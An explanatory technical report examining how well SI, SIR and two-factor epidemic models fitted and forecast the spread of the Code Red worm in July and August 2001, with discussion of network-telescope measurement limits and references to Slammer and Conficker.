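# How well epidemic models predicted the Code Red, Slammer and Conficker worms

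## Scanning worms, epidemic models and what counts as a prediction

A computer worm is a program that copies itself from one machine to another over a network without a user having to open or install anything. Each copy of a scanning worm tries one network address after another, attacks the same security hole at each, and installs itself wherever the hole is open. Researchers have tested epidemic models most closely against three such worms. Code Red infected more than 359,000 computers in less than 14 hours on July 19, 2001 (Moore, Shannon and Brown, *Code-Red*). Slammer infected over 90% of vulnerable machines within ten minutes in January 2003 (Zou, Gao and colleagues, *Monitoring and Early Warning for Internet Worms*, 2003). Conficker appeared in late 2008, and Asghari, Ciere and van Eeten still found nearly a million infected machines six years after defenders had cut it off from its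 creators (*Post-Mortem of a Zombie*).

Slammer spread in minutes, Code Red took hours, and Conficker has persisted for years, yet researchers described all three with variations on a single equation from the study of infectious disease. The same equation now appears in work on AI agents that can copy themselves, so it matters how well it predicted the worms. The answer depends a good deal on what counts as a prediction. Fitting a curve to an outbreak that has already ended is much easier than forecasting a number the day before, and the literature on worms does not always distinguish the two.

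### Why random scanning resembles an epidemic

The simplest epidemic models assume random mixing, meaning that an infected individual is equally likely to meet any other member of the population. This is false for people, who mostly infect their families and colleagues, but nearly true for a worm that picks addresses at random. Code Red ran 99 parallel threads on each infected web server, and each thread drew addresses at random from the roughly 4.3 billion (2³²) possible IPv4 addresses. Most of those addresses had no vulnerable server, but if no firewall stood in the way, a vulnerable server in Seoul was as likely to receive the next probe as one in the same building as the infected machine.

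Some worms break the assumption that every address is equally likely to be probed. Code Red II, released in August 2001 and unrelated to the original Code Red, sent only one probe in eight to a fully random address and the rest to addresses near its own. Staniford, Paxson and Weaver (2002), in *How to Own the Internet in Your Spare Time*, judged it significantly harder to model because its spread depends on how vulnerable machines cluster. The 2004 Witty worm broke the assumption through a programming error. Kumar, Paxson and Weaver (2005), in *Exploiting Underlying Structure for Detailed Reconstruction of an Internet-scale Event*, analysed its random-number code and found that it could never generate about 10% of all addresses, so it could not reach roughly the same share of vulnerable machines. Blind scanning also needs a small address space, and Zou and colleagues considered it futile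 under the newer IPv6 system, which has 2¹²⁸ addresses.

### The SI model

Let N be the number of vulnerable hosts on the Internet and *a* the fraction of them that already carry the worm. At the very start, one infected host finds K new victims per hour. Later, some of its hits land on machines that already have the worm, so its yield drops to K(1 − a). There are Na infected hosts, and in a short time dt they add

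N da = (N a) K (1 − a) dt

Dividing both sides by N dt gives the SI model, so named because hosts move from susceptible to infected and stay there:

da/dt = K a (1 − a)

To solve it, move everything containing *a* to one side. The result integrates to ln[a/(1 − a)] = K(t − T), or

a = e^(K(t − T)) / (1 + e^(K(t − T)))

where T is the moment at which half the vulnerable hosts are infected. This is the logistic curve, a stretched S. Well before T the factor (1 − a) is close to 1 and the infection grows exponentially, doubling every ln 2 / K, or about 0.69/K. Well after T it creeps towards 100%, because the few remaining targets are hard to hit by chance. Staniford and colleagues gave the name "random constant spread" to this model of a worm.

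K is more than a fitting constant, which is a large part of the model's appeal. If an infected host sends r scans per unit of time, and each lands on a vulnerable host with probability N/2³², then

K = r N / 2³²

For Code Red, Zou and colleagues used a rate of about six scans a second per infected host and a population of 360,000 vulnerable hosts. At that population, roughly one scan in 11,900 reaches a vulnerable host. Each infected host sends about 21,600 scans an hour, so K is about 1.8 per hour and the doubling time is about 23 minutes. In one of their simulations, which started with ten infected hosts, the worm had infected 1% of the population after 199 minutes and 2% after 223. The formula gives both times to within about three minutes.

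That agreement makes the model look a little more accurate than it is. When they ran the same simulation 100 times, the time to reach the 2% mark ranged from 200 to 258 minutes, because chance in the first few infections shifts the whole curve earlier or later. Rohloff and Basar compared a random version of the model with the smooth one and likewise found that the two differ mainly in the earliest and latest stages. A forecaster who knew K exactly could therefore still be wrong by more than half an hour about when the worm would reach a given level of infection.

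Staniford and colleagues write that the speed of the outbreak depends only on K and "not at all on the number of machines". This is true of the equation when K is fixed, but it is easy to misread because K is proportional to N, the number of vulnerable machines. Doubling N doubles K and halves the doubling time.

They acknowledge that the model assumes nobody patches a machine or switches one off during the outbreak, every host scans at the same rate whatever its processor or connection, and infected hosts stay infected. The model also excludes spread inside private networks behind firewalls. Most later models relaxed one of these assumptions after an outbreak had shown that it mattered.

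### Adding removal

In the SI model a worm never goes away. To let hosts leave the epidemic, epidemiologists add a removal rate γ, the share of infected hosts that owners clean, patch or disconnect per unit of time. If removed hosts are immune, the result is the SIR model (susceptible, infected, removed), also known as the Kermack–McKendrick model. With S, I and R as numbers of hosts and β = K/N, it reads:

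dS/dt = −β S I

dI/dt = β S I − γ I

dR/dt = γ I

The middle line shows that the infected population grows only while S is larger than γ/β. Zou, Gong and Towsley point out in *Code Red Worm Propagation Modeling and Analysis* (2002) that a worm causes no outbreak if it starts with fewer susceptible hosts than this threshold. When every vulnerable host is still susceptible, the condition is K > γ. An infected host stays infectious for 1/γ on average, so in a fully susceptible population it infects K/γ others. That ratio is the reproduction number, R0, and the worm spreads if it exceeds 1. With K at 1.8 per hour, stopping the growth by cleaning alone would require owners to clean infected machines within 33 minutes on average.

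SIR outbreaks also end before every host is infected. The number of infected hosts peaks when the susceptible share has fallen to 1/R0, and the share z that is ever infected satisfies 1 − z = e^(−R0 z). This share is about 80% when R0 is 2 and 98% when R0 is 4.

The SIS model assumes instead that a cleaned host immediately becomes susceptible again. If i is the infected share, then di/dt = K i (1 − i) − γ i. The threshold is the same, but above it the infection settles at a permanent level of 1 − 1/R0. Zou and colleagues reject SIS for a single worm because a patched or cleaned machine will probably be immune to it. This is mostly right, but Code Red was a partial exception because it lived only in memory, so a reboot removed it without fixing the vulnerability. Their objection to SIR seems more serious for medium-term forecasting. SIR removes only infected machines, but people also patch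 machines that never had the worm, which the two-factor model in the same paper accounts for.

All of these thresholds assume that any host can reach any other. If a worm can spread only along particular links, the threshold depends on the shape of the network. In *Thresholds for virus spread on networks*, Draief and Massoulie showed that an outbreak that starts small stays small if the ratio of cure rate to infection rate exceeds the network's spectral radius, a measure of how densely connected it is (formally, the largest eigenvalue of its connection matrix). When every host connects to every other, the spectral radius is about N, and the condition is again γ > K.

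Computer epidemiology began with viruses that spread much more slowly than worms, mainly on floppy disks. From 1991 to 1993 Jeffrey Kephart, Steve White and David Chess of IBM modelled these viruses and compared their models with incident records from a large population of business PCs. *Computer Viruses* (White, Kephart and Chess, 1995) reviews the results. Each virus had a "birth rate" of new infections and a "death rate" of discovery and cleaning, after which the machine became susceptible again, as in the SIS model. A virus died out if its death rate exceeded its birth rate. A virus above this threshold rose slowly to a plateau, and its growth could be close to linear because people swapped disks mostly with the same few others. The models therefore implied that viruses would be a contained nuisance. *Computers and epidemiology* (Kephart, White and Chess, 1993) concluded that viruses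 were far rarer than many had claimed and spread nowhere near exponentially, and *Measuring and modeling computer virus prevalence* (1993) put many known viruses below the threshold. The incident data supported these conclusions for disk-borne viruses. As Zou and colleagues noted in 2002, a worm that can contact any address directly does not depend on the local sharing that kept growth slow.

### Counting the infected

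Nobody can inspect every computer on the Internet, so every measured curve of a worm's spread is inferred. The main instrument is the network telescope, a block of unused addresses that should receive no legitimate traffic. The traffic it does receive comes largely from scanners, attacks and misconfigured machines. Engineers describe a block's size by the number of leading bits its addresses share. A /8 holds 16.8 million addresses and receives one in 256 of a worm's random scans, while a /16 receives one in 65,536.

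A small telescope sees infected hosts late. If a telescope covers a fraction p of all addresses, a host scanning at rate r takes 1/(rp) on average to hit it. Moore, Shannon and colleagues (2004), in *Network Telescopes*, calculated the delays for a host that scans ten addresses a second, about the pace of Code Red:

| Telescope | Addresses | Average wait for the first packet | Wait that covers 95% of hosts |
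|---|---|---|---|
| /8 | 16.8 million | 26 seconds | 1.3 minutes |
| /14 | 262,144 | 27 minutes | 1.4 hours |
| /16 | 65,536 | 1.8 hours | 5.5 hours |
| /24 | 256 | 19 days | 58 days |

A two-hour delay is a serious problem when an outbreak runs its course within a day. In a simulation of a worm like Code Red, the host count from a /8 telescope matched the true curve, while the count from a /16 lagged behind it and lost the logistic shape. A model fitted to the /16 data would have reflected the telescope's limitations as much as the worm's spread.

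There are two ways to avoid the delay. One is to count scans regardless of who sent them, since total scans rise and fall with the current number of infected hosts. Staniford and colleagues fitted Code Red's scan rate for this reason. The other is to correct the host count. An infected host that the monitors have not yet seen has a known chance of being seen in the next minute, so dividing the number of newly seen hosts by that chance estimates how many are still unseen. Zou and colleagues tested this correction in simulation. With 131,072 monitored addresses, it recovered the true curve well until the late stage. With 16,384, the chance per minute was only about one in 700, and dividing by such a small number amplified the noise. The method also assumes that infected hosts keep scanning at a steady rate, which is no longer true once hosts are cleaned.

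Traffic from fast worms can also overload the telescope's own connection. Kumar and colleagues found that the resulting packet loss made the scan rates of Witty-infected machines look systematically too low. Degen, Kempen and colleagues report in *Through a Smaller Lens* that two major telescopes have shrunk by 34% and 96% in ten years, as unused IPv4 addresses became scarce.

Once a worm has been around for days, the bigger problem is that one infected computer can appear under a new address each time it reconnects, because many Internet providers assign addresses temporarily. Between August 2 and 16, 2001, Moore and colleagues saw two million addresses sending out Code Red, but no more than 143,000 active in any ten minutes. In many blocks of addresses, they found that far more addresses had carried the worm over the two weeks than were active in any two-hour period, up to fifteen times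 as many. They concluded that address counts are not an accurate measure over periods longer than 24 hours.

Counting addresses instead underestimates infections when an office or household shares one public address, because a dozen infected machines then look like one. Moore and colleagues tried to identify shared addresses by their unusually high scan rates, but scan rates varied too much among ordinary machines for this to work. They had no estimate of the size of the undercount.

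A sinkhole is a server that takes over an address which infected machines contact for instructions, and logs each connection. It can detect machines that no longer scan, but its address counts also misstate the number of machines. The Register (2015) reported 12 million addresses reaching a Conficker sinkhole in six weeks, from roughly a million machines. Where each machine sends a unique identifier, the machines can be counted directly. Slides from UC Santa Barbara (2013) on Torpig, a network of hijacked computers whose software sent an identifier derived from the hard disk, show 1.2 million addresses for about 180,000 machines.

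The best-known Code Red curve is a cumulative count of addresses, each added when it first sent a probe, so it cannot fall when owners clean their machines. An SI curve may match a cumulative count closely while the number of active machines is already shrinking.

### Fits, forecasts and what the data can reveal

Fitting a model means choosing its parameters after seeing the data, whereas forecasting requires fixing them before the outcome is known. The logistic curve has three adjustable numbers in practice (K, T and the height of the plateau), and adjusting all three will make it roughly match almost anything that accelerates, slows down and levels off. A good fit is therefore fairly weak evidence that the mechanism is right. The K of 1.8 for Code Red is a fitted value. A respectable middle course is to fit the first hours of an outbreak and forecast the rest.

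The most demanding kind of forecast would be to calculate K before a worm's release, from its scan rate and the number of vulnerable machines. For Code Red, such a forecast could have been badly wrong. Zou, Gong and Towsley cite a survey that found about 6 million servers running the targeted Microsoft software in June 2001, and suppose that fewer than 2 million were online on July 19. With 2 million servers and six scans a second, the formula gives a K of 10 per hour, or a doubling time of four minutes. The fitted value gives 23 minutes. Many of those servers were patched or ran a version of Windows that the worm could not infect, and no one knew how many vulnerable servers remained until the outbreak.

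Even a perfect measurement of early growth would not have revealed N, the number of vulnerable hosts, because N is not identifiable from early growth, meaning that several sets of parameter values fit the data equally well. Early growth depends on K, which depends only on the product of N and the scan rate r. Six scans a second with 360,000 vulnerable hosts gives a K of 1.8 per hour, as does twelve scans a second with 180,000 hosts or three with 720,000. Moore and colleagues showed that scan counts cannot separate r from N even after the outbreak is over, because the two enter the formula for the entire curve only as a product. Host counts do reveal N, but only once the curve starts to bend, and by then most of the damage is done.

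Measuring the scan rate separately avoids this problem, for instance by watching the outgoing traffic of a network with an infected machine inside it. For Code Red, Zou, Gao and colleagues calculated their figure of six scans a second from K = 1.8 and N = 360,000, so it can't serve as an independent check on either value. The CAIDA study observed about 11 probes a second per host. With 360,000 hosts, that rate would make K about 3.3, nearly double the fitted figure. Repeated probes to the same address might account for some of the gap, but the growth curve can't be used to determine whether they do.

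Removal causes a similar ambiguity. Early infections in the SIR model grow at a rate of K − γ, where γ is the removal rate, so a worm with a K of 1.8 and no removal initially grows as fast as one with a K of 2.3 and a γ of 0.5. The first will infect every vulnerable host, while the second, which has an R0 of 4.6, will eventually disappear.

### Shape, speed, size and duration

A model of an outbreak can be right about one thing and wrong about the next, so it makes sense to mark it separately on four. The three basic models commit themselves to quite different answers:

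| Model | Shape of the infected population | Early growth rate | Size | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SI | S-curve | K | all N hosts | permanent |
| SIR | rise, peak and decline | K − γ | share set by R0, always below 100% | temporary |
| SIS | S-curve to a plateau | K − γ | 1 − 1/R0 infected at any one time | permanent if R0 exceeds 1 |

Shape is the easiest test to pass, especially when the data stop before the decline. Scanning worms are best suited to the test of speed, because K has a physical meaning and a telescope can measure doubling times well. Size is harder to score because the SI model takes N as an input, and matching the final count is not a prediction if that count was used to set N. After the first day, the count may also be of addresses rather than infected machines.

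How long an outbreak lasts depends on how quickly people clean their machines and on the worm's code. Code Red stopped spreading at midnight UTC on July 19 because it was programmed to. As Zou and colleagues say, only someone who had read the code could have predicted the stop.

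## Code Red in 2001 and the first logistic fit

Code Red exploited a flaw in IIS, Microsoft's web server software. The security company eEye disclosed the flaw on June 18, 2001, Microsoft released a patch eight days later, and the worm appeared on July 12. *Code-Red Worms*, a history by CAIDA, the San Diego measurement centre whose network telescope recorded the outbreak, explains why the first version barely spread. Its random number generator started from the same fixed seed on every machine, so each new copy went through the same addresses in the same order and mostly retried machines that older copies had already tried.

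With a fixed seed, only the copies furthest along the address list find new hosts, so the infected population grows linearly, by about K hosts an hour in total instead of K for each infected host. When K is 1.8, that is about 43 new hosts a day.

The error also helped Moore and colleagues trace the worm's origins. They reproduced the generator and worked out the list of addresses each copy would try. The first three machines to probe their telescope were on none of these lists, so the researchers concluded that whoever released the worm had infected them by hand. The machines appeared to be in Cambridge, Massachusetts; Atlanta; and Foshan, China.

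At about 10:00 UTC on July 19, a corrected version appeared, almost identical except that it gave each copy its own random seed. The number of infected hosts grew exponentially from 11:00 to 16:30, peaking at more than 2,000 new infections a minute, and the CAIDA team had counted 359,104 infected addresses by midnight UTC. The worm then stopped spreading, as it was programmed to do on the 20th of every month, and began flooding the White House website with traffic.

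The best-known count has a weakness near the peak of new infections, where the curve bends. Moore and Shannon (2001) explain in *The Spread of the Code-Red Worm (CRv2)* that a campus router began blocking the worm's traffic at 16:30 UTC, which cut off the main telescope. For the rest of the day they relied on sampled traffic records and two much smaller networks, and one gap in the records lasted half an hour.

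### The fit

Stuart Staniford, who ran a small security company, posted the first epidemic model of the outbreak less than eight hours after it ended. In *Code-Red: An analytic model of its spread* (2001), he called it "late night, hasty math". He fitted the curve by hand to hourly counts of scans that Ken Eichman had recorded at the Chemical Abstracts Service in Ohio. Later that day, in *Re: CodeRed: the next generation*, he reported that data from three sites all gave a K of about 1.8 per hour.

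The 2002 paper by Staniford and colleagues kept that value, with the halfway point T at 11.9 hours and a plateau of 510,000 scans an hour. Eichman's network received about 13,300 scans an hour before the outbreak. Adding that background to the published curve gives the right-hand column below:

| Hour of July 19 | Scans counted | Fitted curve plus background |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 16,819 | 16,000 |
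| 10 | 36,589 | 29,500 |
| 11 | 116,083 | 97,600 |
| 12 | 295,348 | 291,200 |
| 13 | 466,542 | 461,400 |
| 14 | 520,973 | 511,900 |
| 15 | 513,513 | 521,400 |
| 16 | 513,894 | 523,000 |

From hour 12 onwards the curve is within 2% of the data. It is 16–20% too low in hours 10 and 11, but the worm was growing so fast that the curve lags the data by only about ten minutes. The fit is good, but it is a weaker test of the model than it appears, because only about five of these readings fall between the background and the plateau, and Staniford could adjust three numbers.

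The timing has some independent support. The 2002 paper labels the hours as Central time, but Ohio keeps Eastern time. If the hours are Eastern, T would be 15:54 UTC. Moore and colleagues fitted the same model to their own host counts, with 360,000 hosts and a K of 1.6, and put T at 16:00 UTC.

Staniford and colleagues fitted their model to the number of scans rather than the number of infected machines because Eichman's network, with 65,536 addresses, was too small to give a timely count of machines. It never received scans from more than about 115,000 different machines in an hour. The model ignores people switching machines off at night and assumes that infecting a machine twice does not make it scan faster. Staniford and colleagues acknowledged these simplifications, among others, and both turned out to matter for Code Red.

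Because scanning had stopped increasing hours before midnight, the authors also drew a stronger inference, that the worm was close to saturation and had found most of the servers it would ever find. When another researcher objected that the worm had switched itself off before saturating, Staniford (2001), in *Re: CodeRed Activity*, conceded the point but maintained that it had been "fairly close to saturated". Roessler (2001), in *code red timing in July*, was struck that the programmed stop came just hours after saturation, and wondered whether the attacker had estimated K and timed the release accordingly.

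A plateau could also appear if people were removing machines as fast as the worm infected new ones, or if networks were too congested to carry more scans, so it does not prove saturation. Moore and Shannon thought the worm would have infected more hosts if it had kept going. Eichman's table also ends at about 21:00 UTC. Zou and colleagues report that scanning fell in the last hours before midnight, which the SI model cannot reproduce. They estimate that the worm had reached only about 60% of vulnerable machines online.

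### Deriving the speed from the code

K can also be estimated from the worm's program, without any growth data. Code Red ran 99 scanning threads, and each waited up to 21 seconds for an address to answer before trying another. Most addresses never answered. If none had, each infected host would have tried 99/21, or about 4.7, addresses a second, which is roughly 17,000 an hour. With 359,000 vulnerable hosts,

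K = 17,000 × 359,000 / 2³² ≈ 1.4 per hour

The doubling time is then 29 minutes. Staniford's fit gives 23 minutes, and the K of 1.6 from the CAIDA host counts gives 26. The 29-minute estimate is close to both for a calculation that uses only two constants in the code and one host count, but nobody had the host count in advance.

Either a higher scan rate or a larger vulnerable population could explain the gap between 1.4 and 1.8, but the growth curve doesn't show which is right. The rate of 4.7 scans a second is a minimum, because threads that received a quick answer moved on early. A K of 1.8 requires six scans a second, which would have taken quick answers to about one probe in five. That seems high for a mostly empty address space. Alternatively, more machines may have been vulnerable than the CAIDA team counted. At 4.7 scans a second, a K of 1.8 implies about 455,000 vulnerable hosts,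 and the worm would have reached just under 80% of them by midnight.

Direct measurements of the scan rate give conflicting values of K. The CAIDA telescope recorded about 11 probes a second per host. Windows at that time normally sent an unanswered connection request three times before giving up after 21 seconds, so if those probes were individual packets, each host was trying fewer than four new addresses a second, and K was about 1.1. Eichman's plateau of 510,000 scans an hour across 65,536 addresses scales up to 9.3 million a second for the whole Internet, or 26 for each of 359,000 hosts. Dividing by three again gives a K of about 2.6. Some machines may have been running several copies of the worm, which CERT/CC (2001), the computer emergency centre at Carnegie Mellon University, reported was possible. If so, the number of scans did not reliably indicate the number of infected machines.

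A later estimate of much slower growth is harder to defend. *Inside the Slammer Worm* (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003), co-written by all three people who produced the earlier fit, gives Code Red a doubling time of 37 minutes but does not show how it was calculated. That corresponds to a K of 1.1, or about threefold growth an hour, but Eichman's scans, with the background subtracted, grew more than fourfold between hours 10 and 11. The 37 minutes may come from mistaking 1/K for the doubling time. With the CAIDA team's K of 1.6, 1/K is 37.5 minutes, which is how long the infection takes to grow by a factor of 2.7, while doubling takes 26 minutes.

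### Forecasting the August restart

Code Red was programmed to start spreading again on the first of the month, and some infected machines with wrong clocks had never stopped spreading it. Forecasters therefore had twelve days' notice of a second outbreak of the same program.

On July 26, CERT/CC forecast that the worm would resume at midnight UTC on August 1 and probably compromise nearly all vulnerable systems by August 2. It estimated that a single infected host could lead to complete infection in under 18 hours. This was cautious compared with the spread in July, since the logistic curve with a K of 1.8 takes less than ten hours to go from one infected host in 359,000 to 99% infected. On July 30, in *Hard data on network impact of the "Code Red" worm?* (2001), CAIDA's k claffy forecast 100,000 to 300,000 infected machines "within a few hours" and warned that patching was slow.

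Official warnings focused on the damage the worm could do. CERT/CC's *Public Alert about the Code Red worm* (2001), issued jointly with Microsoft, an FBI centre and others, warned that it could disrupt electronic commerce, email and entertainment. ABC News' *Warning* (2001) reported official concern that it could significantly slow web traffic.

The worm restarted on schedule but spread slowly at first. IT World Canada reported 76 infections in the first hour, 495 in the fourth and 13,487 in the tenth. By the end of the day, the CAIDA telescope had recorded about 275,000 infected addresses. CERT/CC's forecast of when the worm would run out of new hosts was therefore quite accurate. The day's total fell within claffy's range, but the worm took most of the day to reach it.

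The forecasts of serious disruption were much less accurate. In IT World Canada's *Code Red wakes up with a whimper*, the head of a security firm said the infections on the first night were "nowhere near the catastrophic levels that had been predicted". An epidemic model could not have helped much to predict disruption, because it counts infected machines and leaves out how much traffic the network can carry.

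It could have helped Alan Paller of the SANS Institute, a security training organisation. He told reporters, in a story carried by Crosswalk, that the original worm had taken seven days to reach full speed, so nobody would know for another week whether the danger had passed. Those seven days were the gap between the release of the faulty version and that of the corrected one, which took only hours to reach full speed.

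A numerical forecast made on July 31 would still have overestimated the worm's speed. Moore and colleagues had been checking a random sample of 10,000 of July's infected machines every day, and owners had patched about 32% of them by the time the worm restarted. Reducing July's K by that amount gives 1.2 per hour, or a doubling time of 34 minutes, but the actual doubling time was an hour or more.

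Staniford did better by waiting for data. At 17:00 UTC on August 1, in another *Re: CodeRed Activity* message, he fitted the model to hourly counts from a site run by Dave Goldsmith. The counts had ended several hours earlier, while growth was still exponential. He estimated that K was about 0.75 and that the number of vulnerable hosts was about 45% of July's, and forecast that the worm would saturate by early afternoon in California. That evening, in *CRv2 August 1st dynamics* (2001), he revised K to 0.7 and reported that the worm had "pretty much saturated".

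Staniford's prediction was a real forecast, and its timing was about right. Bellovin (2001), in *Re: Code Red growth stats*, calculated that infections had been multiplying by 1.6 to 1.8 every hour, but by only 1.16 in the hour to 14:00 Eastern time. Growth was therefore already slowing when Staniford posted, although the data he used did not show it.

The estimate of K was less certain. Goldsmith had said traffic was rising by about 75% an hour, and Staniford thought his K of 0.75 confirmed this. But in the model the infected population at first grows by a factor of e^K an hour, so 75% growth gives a K of ln 1.75, or 0.56. Goldsmith's scan counts rose 38-fold over the last six hours of his table, whereas a K of 0.75 implies a 90-fold rise. Bellovin's ratios and the counts in the press also suggest a K between 0.5 and 0.6. The value of 0.7 comes from fitting the whole day's curve. Removal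 may explain part of the difference, because owners were by then patching and rebooting machines, and early growth measures K minus the removal rate, γ.

### How many vulnerable machines remained

Because the code had not changed, Staniford and colleagues attributed the whole fall in K to a smaller vulnerable population. Going from 1.8 to 0.7 meant that a little less than 40% of the vulnerable systems remained. (They then describe this as slightly more than half having been fixed, which is looser than their own figure.) Other evidence gives a wide range of answers:

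| Evidence | August as a share of July |
|---|---|
| Early growth in August (K of 0.56 against 1.8) | 31% |
| Fits to the whole curve (K of 0.7 against 1.8) | 39% |
| Active addresses in the busiest ten minutes of August 2–16, against July's total | 40% |
| Hosts implied by the peak infection rate, against July's total | 47% |
| July's infected machines still unpatched at the restart | 68% |
| Addresses infected in the first day, against July's total | 77% |

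The 47% follows from the slope of the logistic curve, which is steepest at the halfway point, when the worm infects NK/4 hosts an hour. Moore and colleagues recorded a peak of 29,710 new infections in an hour. With K at 0.7, that peak implies that N, the number of vulnerable hosts, was about 170,000.

The daily address count is the outlier, and probably the least comparable figure. It covers 24 hours in August but only 14 in July, so machines had more time in August to reappear under new addresses. The blocked telescope may also have lowered July's count. Roessler (2001), in *Code Red, Virus Growth, and some misunderstandings*, also argued that the longer spreading phase in August made the raw counts misleading. He treated the ratio of growth rates as the ratio of susceptible machines and concluded that July had 2.3 times as many as August.

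The patch survey is more of a problem for the fit, since it suggests that two-thirds of the machines infected in July were still unpatched. But the worm could not necessarily reach every unpatched machine, because some Internet providers had blocked web traffic to and from their customers, and some owners had presumably switched IIS off. Patching, blocking and switching off IIS all lower K, so the fit measured how many machines were both vulnerable and reachable. A range of 40–50% seems the most plausible. The model got the relative size of the second outbreak roughly right, but attributing the whole decline to repairs was too hasty.

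The larger wave of patching came after the restart, when the patched share in the survey rose from 32% to 64%. A model with a fixed removal rate would also have failed to predict this increase.

### Reinfection, resurgence and Code Red II

Once the August outbreak had saturated, Staniford expected infected machines to go on scanning until their owners fixed them. He wrote that rebooting would not help much, because the worm would return within an hour or two. That is consistent with the scan rate, since 143,000 infected hosts each trying six addresses a second would hit a given vulnerable machine about every 83 minutes on average. On July 19, with more than twice as many infected hosts, the interval was closer to half an hour, and many machines were infected while their owners were installing the patch.

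The infected population did not level off, however. On the evening of August 1, the CAIDA count began rising again after a dip. In *Code Red growth stats*, claffy (2001) suggested that students might be going home and starting their web servers, or that administrators might have rebooted their machines, assumed they were clean and left for the day. Moore and colleagues found that, over the following weeks, infections rose sharply at around 8 a.m. local time, fell as people left work, and dipped at weekends. They suspected that many infected machines were office computers whose users did not know they were running a web server. N, the number of vulnerable machines, is constant in the SI model, but the number online changed with the working day.

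The worm also came back every month. It was coded to spread only from the 1st to the 19th, which explains the pauses, but Staniford and colleagues could not explain why it gained strength with each return. They suggest that people may have been adding vulnerable machines to the Internet, since Windows 2000 Server installed IIS by default. Epidemiologists model this by adding births, so that new susceptible hosts replace the ones that leave. With N fixed, no value of K can produce outbreaks that grow from month to month.

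Code Red II, an unrelated worm that exploited the same flaw, appeared on August 4 and suppressed the original Code Red until October 1, when Code Red II shut itself down as programmed. It survived a reboot, installed a back door that gave outsiders full control of the machine, and ran 300 scanning threads, or 600 if the system language was Chinese. It sent half of its probes to addresses in the same /8 as the infected machine, three-eighths to the same /16, and the remaining eighth to addresses across the Internet.

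This preference matters only because vulnerable machines cluster in the address space, which makes an address near an infected host likelier to be vulnerable than a distant one. Suppose an infected host sends ten probes a second and its /16 contains 100 vulnerable machines. Its probes within the /16 will find about 21 of them an hour at first. Its fully random probes, with 143,000 vulnerable machines worldwide, will find one every seven hours or so. The worm can overrun that network in well under an hour and then spread more slowly to others, so the total is a sum of many small S-curves that start at different times, and no single K describes it.

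Roessler nevertheless expected Code Red II's probes to follow a logistic curve. This could not be tested with the CAIDA data, because the telescope recorded no visible change when the new worm arrived. Code Red II ran more threads but sent few probes outside its own part of the address space, and Moore and colleagues could not tell the two worms apart without the contents of the packets.

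## The two-factor model of 2002 and how far Code Red had spread

An SI curve can rise or level off but never fall, yet on July 19 Code Red's scans fell for several hours before the worm's programmed stop. *Possible CodeRed Connection Attempts* (Eichman, 2001) compares hourly counts from the Chemical Abstracts Service with Dave Goldsmith's from another network of the same size. *Code Red worm address generator pattern* (Eichman, 2001) confirms that the hours are in Eastern Daylight Time, four hours behind UTC. At both sites scans peaked between 18:00 and 19:00 UTC. In the hour starting at 22:00 they were 8–10% below the peak, and in the last hour before midnight they were 14% below it at the Chemical Abstracts Service and 30% below it at Goldsmith's site.

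The two sites' figures for that last hour probably differ because Goldsmith's clock was slow. While the worm was growing, Goldsmith's counts ran ten to twelve minutes ahead of Eichman's. With a slow clock, Goldsmith's last hour would have run past midnight and included about ten minutes with almost no scans, so Eichman's 14% is the safer figure.

The CAIDA data seemed to show a much larger loss. Moore and Shannon counted an infected host as inactive after its last observed traffic, and Zou and colleagues read from the resulting graph that more than 150,000 of some 350,000 infected machines had become inactive before midnight. Some of those machines were probably still scanning. After the main telescope lost its traffic at 16:30 UTC, a host trying ten addresses a second would have hit the two small backup networks only about once every 55 minutes, so a machine that scanned until midnight could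 easily have last been recorded an hour earlier. Moore and colleagues did find that most hosts became inactive in the final hour. They also seem to have become less sure of the daytime losses, since they changed "many" machines being patched, rebooted or filtered during the day on the July 2001 web page to "a few" in the 2002 paper.

### The equations

Zou, Gong and Towsley built the two-factor model to explain the decline. The first factor is human countermeasures, which remove both infected and uninfected hosts from the epidemic. The second is a falling infection rate, which they attribute to congestion and router failures caused by the worm's scans.

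The model starts from SIR, with S, I and R as the numbers of susceptible, infected and cleaned hosts. It adds Q, the number of hosts that people patch, shield or disconnect before the worm gets to them. Every host is in one of the four groups, so S + I + R + Q = N. The number ever infected is J = I + R. Then:

dS/dt = −β(t) S I − dQ/dt

dI/dt = β(t) S I − γ I

dR/dt = γ I

dQ/dt = μ S J

β(t) = β₀ (1 − I/N)^η

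The term γI is the same as in SIR. The term μSJ models awareness as a second epidemic. Few people protect their machines at first because few have heard of the worm. Protection speeds up as J grows, then slows again as unprotected machines run out. The term uses J rather than I, so machines that owners have already cleaned still add to awareness.

The last line makes the infection rate fall as the worm spreads, and the exponent η sets how sharply it falls. If η is zero, the rate is constant. If μ is also zero, the model reduces to the SIR model, and if γ is zero as well, it reduces to the SI model.

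Zou and colleagues modeled Code Red with a million hosts, one of them infected at the start, and set η = 3, γ = 0.05, μ = 0.06/N and β₀ = 0.8/N. At these rates, an infected host initially infects 0.8 others per unit of time, and owners clean 5% of infected machines in the same period.

The infection grows exponentially at first, at a net rate of 0.75 per unit. The slowdown sets in early. When a fifth of all hosts carry the worm, around t = 18, each one is spreading it at only about half its original rate, because 0.8³ is 0.51. The infected population peaks at t = 29, by which point the equations give roughly this division:

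| State at t = 29 | Share of all hosts |
|---|---|
| Carrying the worm | 39% |
| Infected earlier, since cleaned | 21% |
| Protected before infection | 15% |
| Still susceptible | 25% |

The number of infected hosts stops growing when β(t)S equals γ. By then, β(t)S has fallen from 0.8 to about 0.05 because three-quarters of the hosts are no longer susceptible and each infected host is spreading the worm at 23% of its initial rate (0.61³). After that, owners clean machines faster than the worm infects new ones, and by t = 40 the infected population is 22% below its peak. If the outbreak continued indefinitely, about three-quarters of all hosts would catch the worm at some point.

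### Four simulated outbreaks

Zou and colleagues also simulated the worm host by host, to separate the effects of the two factors. They again used a million hosts, this time with ten infected at the start, and ran each of four scenarios 100 times:

| Scenario | Countermeasures | Infection rate |
|---|---|---|
| SI model | none | constant |
| Slowdown only | none | falls as the worm spreads |
| Countermeasures only | removed hosts kept at half the number ever infected | constant |
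| Two-factor model | removed hosts kept at half the number ever infected | falls as the worm spreads |

An infected host initially waits ten time units between infection attempts. In the slowdown scenarios, the average wait rises with the square of the share of hosts ever infected, reaching about 48 units when that share is half. With both factors included, growth began to slow at about 50% of the population, far earlier than in the SI run. The 2002 paper describes this as closer to CAIDA's cumulative count of infected addresses, whose growth also slows early.

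That bend is poor evidence, though, because CAIDA's rate of new infections peaked at about the time the main telescope stopped detecting the worm. Before 16:30 UTC, the telescope would typically have registered a newly infected machine within half a minute. Afterwards, the small networks would have taken closer to an hour, so the cumulative count would have bent even if the worm had not slowed.

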